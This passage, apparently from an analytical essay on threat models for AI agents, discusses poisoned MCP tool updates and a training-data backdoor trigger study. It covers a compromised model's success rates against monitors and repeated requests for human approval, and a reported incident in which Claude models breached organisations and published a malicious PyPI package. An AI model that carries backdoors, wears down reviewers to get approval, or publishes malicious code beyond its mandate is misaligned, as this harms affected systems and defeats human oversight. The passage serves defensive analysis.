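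The package's own code added the attacker's address after the model made its call, so the attack did not require influencing the model. The model could have written the right message to the right person, and a recipient check would have approved it. Limiting the server to approved network addresses probably wouldn't have helped either, because the copy could travel through the same email service as the original. Comparing the new version's code with the old could have revealed the change, and a company that had stayed on an earlier version would have been safe. Researchers who study prompt injection can reasonably leave this attack to the people who review software updates.

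Agents do change who does that review. Errico and colleagues explain that engineers traditionally read the documentation and checked the security of each connection between two systems, whereas MCP lets ordinary users connect a server themselves. When Errico and colleagues wrote, Slack had no official MCP server, but anyone searching for one could install either of two unofficial packages with official-looking names. Postmark-mcp used an old technique, but it reached users who may never have reviewed a software update.

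The same kind of update could have changed the tool's description instead of its code, for instance to tell the model to copy messages to the attacker's address. The model would then have carried out the attack, and a gate that checked recipients could have stopped it. Whether a threat model for agents should cover a tool that was changed after approval therefore depends on what the publisher changed. In both cases, the company can require approval for updates, but it needs someone who can review code as well as descriptions.

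### Poisoned training data

A model's developer is also a supplier, and the training data comes from many other people. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that data an attacker would need to control. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

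The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). To the training text they added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random text, so that the model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. With 250 such documents, the attack worked at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it did not work reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the training text.

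The result undermines the assumption that larger training sets dilute an attack until it fails. It doesn't show that an attacker could take over a purchasing assistant with 250 web pages. The study tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and left open whether the number of documents needed stays constant for much larger models or for harmful behaviour such as inserting flaws into code. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, and the developer's filtering and later training may remove or weaken their effect.

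A content author can publish 250 web pages without any additional access. If a threat model includes people who publish web pages but excludes poisoned training data, it covers the effect a page has on an agent that reads it, but not the effect it might have through a model trained on it. There are practical reasons for this exclusion, since the company that runs the agent can't inspect the training data and months may pass between publication and any effect.

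Whether a threat model needs to exclude supply-chain attacks depends on the defence. A claim that a model resists 99% of injections does not apply to a model with a hidden trigger. But a containment guarantee that already assumes the model obeys the attacker covers a poisoned model too, at least for the actions it limits.

Aljumaily and colleagues tested this assumption. They simulated a fully compromised model that tried every attack in a prepared library. The model always succeeded when the only defences were warnings and detectors that worked through language models. With a monitor that tied the agent's permissions to its task, the model still took some unauthorised action in 23% of episodes, but none that the researchers rated as severe. These actions included writing a false report where the task allowed the agent to write.

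Two small real models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, also ran behind the same monitor. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, and the monitor let it through in 1.3% and 7.7%. These models were easy to fool but had not been poisoned, and a malicious model might produce attacks that the library lacks. Even so, the experiment shows that threat models often don't need to exclude compromised weights. The same threat model oddly treats the code of every tool as trusted, although a company may know far less about a tool's publisher than about the developer of its model.

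### What standards bodies and vendors leave to users

Organisations that advise companies on security are less willing to exclude the supply chain. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, published a list of ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The list includes supply-chain vulnerabilities, such as those in third-party tools and agents.

Protocols and vendors leave much of this risk to users. The June 2025 revision of the MCP specification requires applications to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and says users should understand what a tool does before authorising it. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic has advised users to write their own MCP servers or choose providers they trust, and has said it doesn't audit MCP servers. Errico and colleagues warn that users may mistake a listing in the official MCP registry for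 approval.

OpenClaw also relies on users' judgement. Deng and colleagues report that its settings let users turn off both the sandbox and signature checks on plugins. They cite an audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of community skills. Most of these were presumably mistakes rather than attacks, but attackers can exploit mistakes too.

Asking for consent helps only if people can recognise a bad request. In the study by Song and colleagues, people choosing servers picked malicious ones about as often as if they had chosen at random. Repeated requests make the problem worse. If a reviewer misses one malicious request in ten and each decision is independent, an agent that makes 20 malicious requests has about an 88% chance of getting at least one approved.

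Aljumaily and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. When human approval was the only defence, a compromised model that kept asking got a severe action approved in every episode. Even with a reviewer who never tired or gave in to repetition, it succeeded in 92.6% of episodes. An automatic limit on the number of requests restored some protection. The reviewer's error rates were assumptions, so the figures illustrate how repeated requests can defeat human approval but don't estimate how real employees would perform.

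A company can take on some of this work for its employees. Krakauer and Schaad recommend placing some controls in a gateway between the agent and all its servers, because the developer of one server can't see what the others put into the same context window. The gateway could hold the list of approved servers and block any whose description has changed. Someone at the company would still have to judge whether a server such as a currency converter is safe, but each employee would not have to do it alone.

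### Agents that attack the supply chain

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the package had run on 15 systems.

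The incident weakens the assumption that few attackers have the skill and patience to compromise a software supplier, because more people will be able to attempt it if agents can do the work. That assumption may make it seem safe to exclude supply-chain attacks. The incident doesn't affect the argument that every guarantee needs a trusted base. One incident isn't enough to tell how much more common such attacks will become, and 15 systems is a small number for a public repository.

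The incident also shows why it matters whether a clause excludes an attacker's starting position or a later step. Suppose a company's coding agent has permission to publish packages, and a stranger persuades it by email to publish a malicious one, which the company's other agents then install. The stranger began as a content author, whom nearly every threat model includes, and ended with the powers of a supply-chain attacker. If the threat model excludes supply-chain attacks at every step, it leaves out the most serious result of an attack that is otherwise in scope.

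Metere includes a related case in which an agent, through error or an attacker's influence, writes a new skill, registers it and then uses it. The new skill starts as unverified, just as a stranger's would. A company could apply the same rule to packages that its own agents publish, and treat permission to publish as no less sensitive than permission to make payments.
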